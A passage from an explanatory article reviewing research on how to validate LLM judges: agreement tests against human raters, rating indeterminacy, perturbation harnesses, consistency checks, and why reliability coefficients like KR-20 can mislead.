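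Their own test compares the agreement within a panel of people with the agreement after the judge has replaced one person's label on each item. By default, the test allows disagreement to rise by up to a tenth. If the human panel has an alpha of 0.60, its disagreement is 0.40, which can rise to 0.44, so the mixed panel's alpha can fall to 0.56. Unlike the older test, this one allows different people to label different items. Across 20 datasets and 18 models, judges passed in 71 of 201 cases with the standard prompt and in 95 when each judge used its best prompt. The abstract's "about half" refers to the second figure, which overstates how often judges pass if the researchers picked the best prompt by its results on the same data.

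A judge that passes either test is comparable to one member of the group, but the group's view isn't necessarily the only reasonable one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* is about items with several defensible ratings. For example, the comment "this argument is garbage" is toxic if the guidelines mean any insult, but not if they mean attacks on people. If raters split 6–4 in favor of "toxic", the majority label is "toxic", and a judge that uses the other reading is marked wrong. One alternative in the paper is to compare the full distribution of human ratings with the judge's. A judge that called such comments toxic about 60% of the time would then score better than one that always gave the majority label. Clearer guidelines would also remove this ambiguity, though probably not the ambiguities in a law exam.

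### Three sets of practical checks

Developers who can't collect thousands of labels can still test a judge for common faults. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a free tool from the research organisation RAND that creates altered copies of outputs. Some alterations should change the verdict, such as rewriting an answer to break the rubric, while others should not, such as paraphrasing the answer, lengthening it without changing its content, or adding blank lines. The tool also submits identical copies to check whether the verdict stays the same.

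In these tests, none of the four judges was reliable on all four benchmarks. One benchmark used records of AI agents at work. When the tool edited records to break the rules, Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 of 16 and Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 14. When it edited records to follow the rules, Claude accepted 15 of 16 and Gemini accepted 12. With so few records, these differences could be chance. On the other three benchmarks, the tool changed the layout of answers, and on two of them the judges did worst after such changes. Dev and colleagues take this to mean that typos would disrupt judges more than changes in meaning, but the layout changes affected only spacing and indentation.

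A rewritten answer that clearly breaks the rubric is also easier to catch than an ordinary mistake. Specificity measured on such answers will probably be too high, so it shouldn't go into the correction formula.

Norman and colleagues use existing human labels instead. They measure the judge's agreement with people, corrected for chance, then run each comparison three to five times in both orders to detect unstable verdicts and position bias. They turn off caching, because returning stored verdicts would make the judge look perfectly consistent. They also set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0. Earlier studies they cite found that judges repeated more than 95% of their verdicts at that setting but as few as 70% at a temperature of 1. A developer should therefore test a judge at the temperature it will run at.

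According to Lagonsin, Google's October 2026 guidance is to have the judge grade the same item repeatedly to check stability, compare its grades with experts' using a measure that corrects for chance, and use several judges. Using several judges includes giving each criterion its own judge and running at least two different models on every output. Google says agreement between models can help teams spot deteriorating evaluations without immediate human review.

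That advice needs care, because agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right. In the Singapore study, 14 judges passed most of the invalid feedback, so they would have agreed with one another on much of it while being wrong. Stable grades are also weak evidence of correctness, though disagreement and instability are useful warnings. Of the checks in these three sets, only the comparison with human labels can show how many of a model's real mistakes the judge lets through.

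### A reliability score that hardly depends on the judge

Some statistics that need no human labels don't measure the judge at all. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) examines KR-20, a coefficient from educational testing that is high when answers that meet one criterion also tend to meet the others. Zhu built 210 short science answers, each with a checklist of ten points, so that the correct verdict on every point was known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded them, and 180 of its replies were usable.

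KR-20 was 0.5223 for Claude's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. A perfect judge would therefore have had almost the same coefficient, so 0.52 is not evidence that a judge is mediocre. The coefficient mostly reflects how much the answers differ in quality. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, it ranged from 0.01 when all the answers were about equally good to 0.68 when they differed widely. Claude's coefficient was so close to that of the correct verdicts partly by luck. The same number of errors scattered at random would have lowered it to about 0.47, but Claude's errors came in clusters, which pushed it back up.

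Two other statistics had the same fault. One is a dependability index that people can mistake for the chance of a correct pass or fail. It was 0.54 to 0.68 for the perfect verdicts, depending on the pass mark, while Claude's actual accuracy was 0.90 to 0.96. The other, Livingston–Lewis accuracy, was 0.75 to 0.85 for the perfect verdicts because it counts the choice of checklist points as a source of error.

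Zhu recommends also calculating any such coefficient on the correct labels, and reporting how often the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects. Claude accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. Its specificity was therefore about 0.90 and its sensitivity 0.999, so the correction would divide by 0.895 and hardly magnify any errors. The labels also made it clear where to improve the checklists, because five of the 130 points accounted for 25 of the 85 errors.
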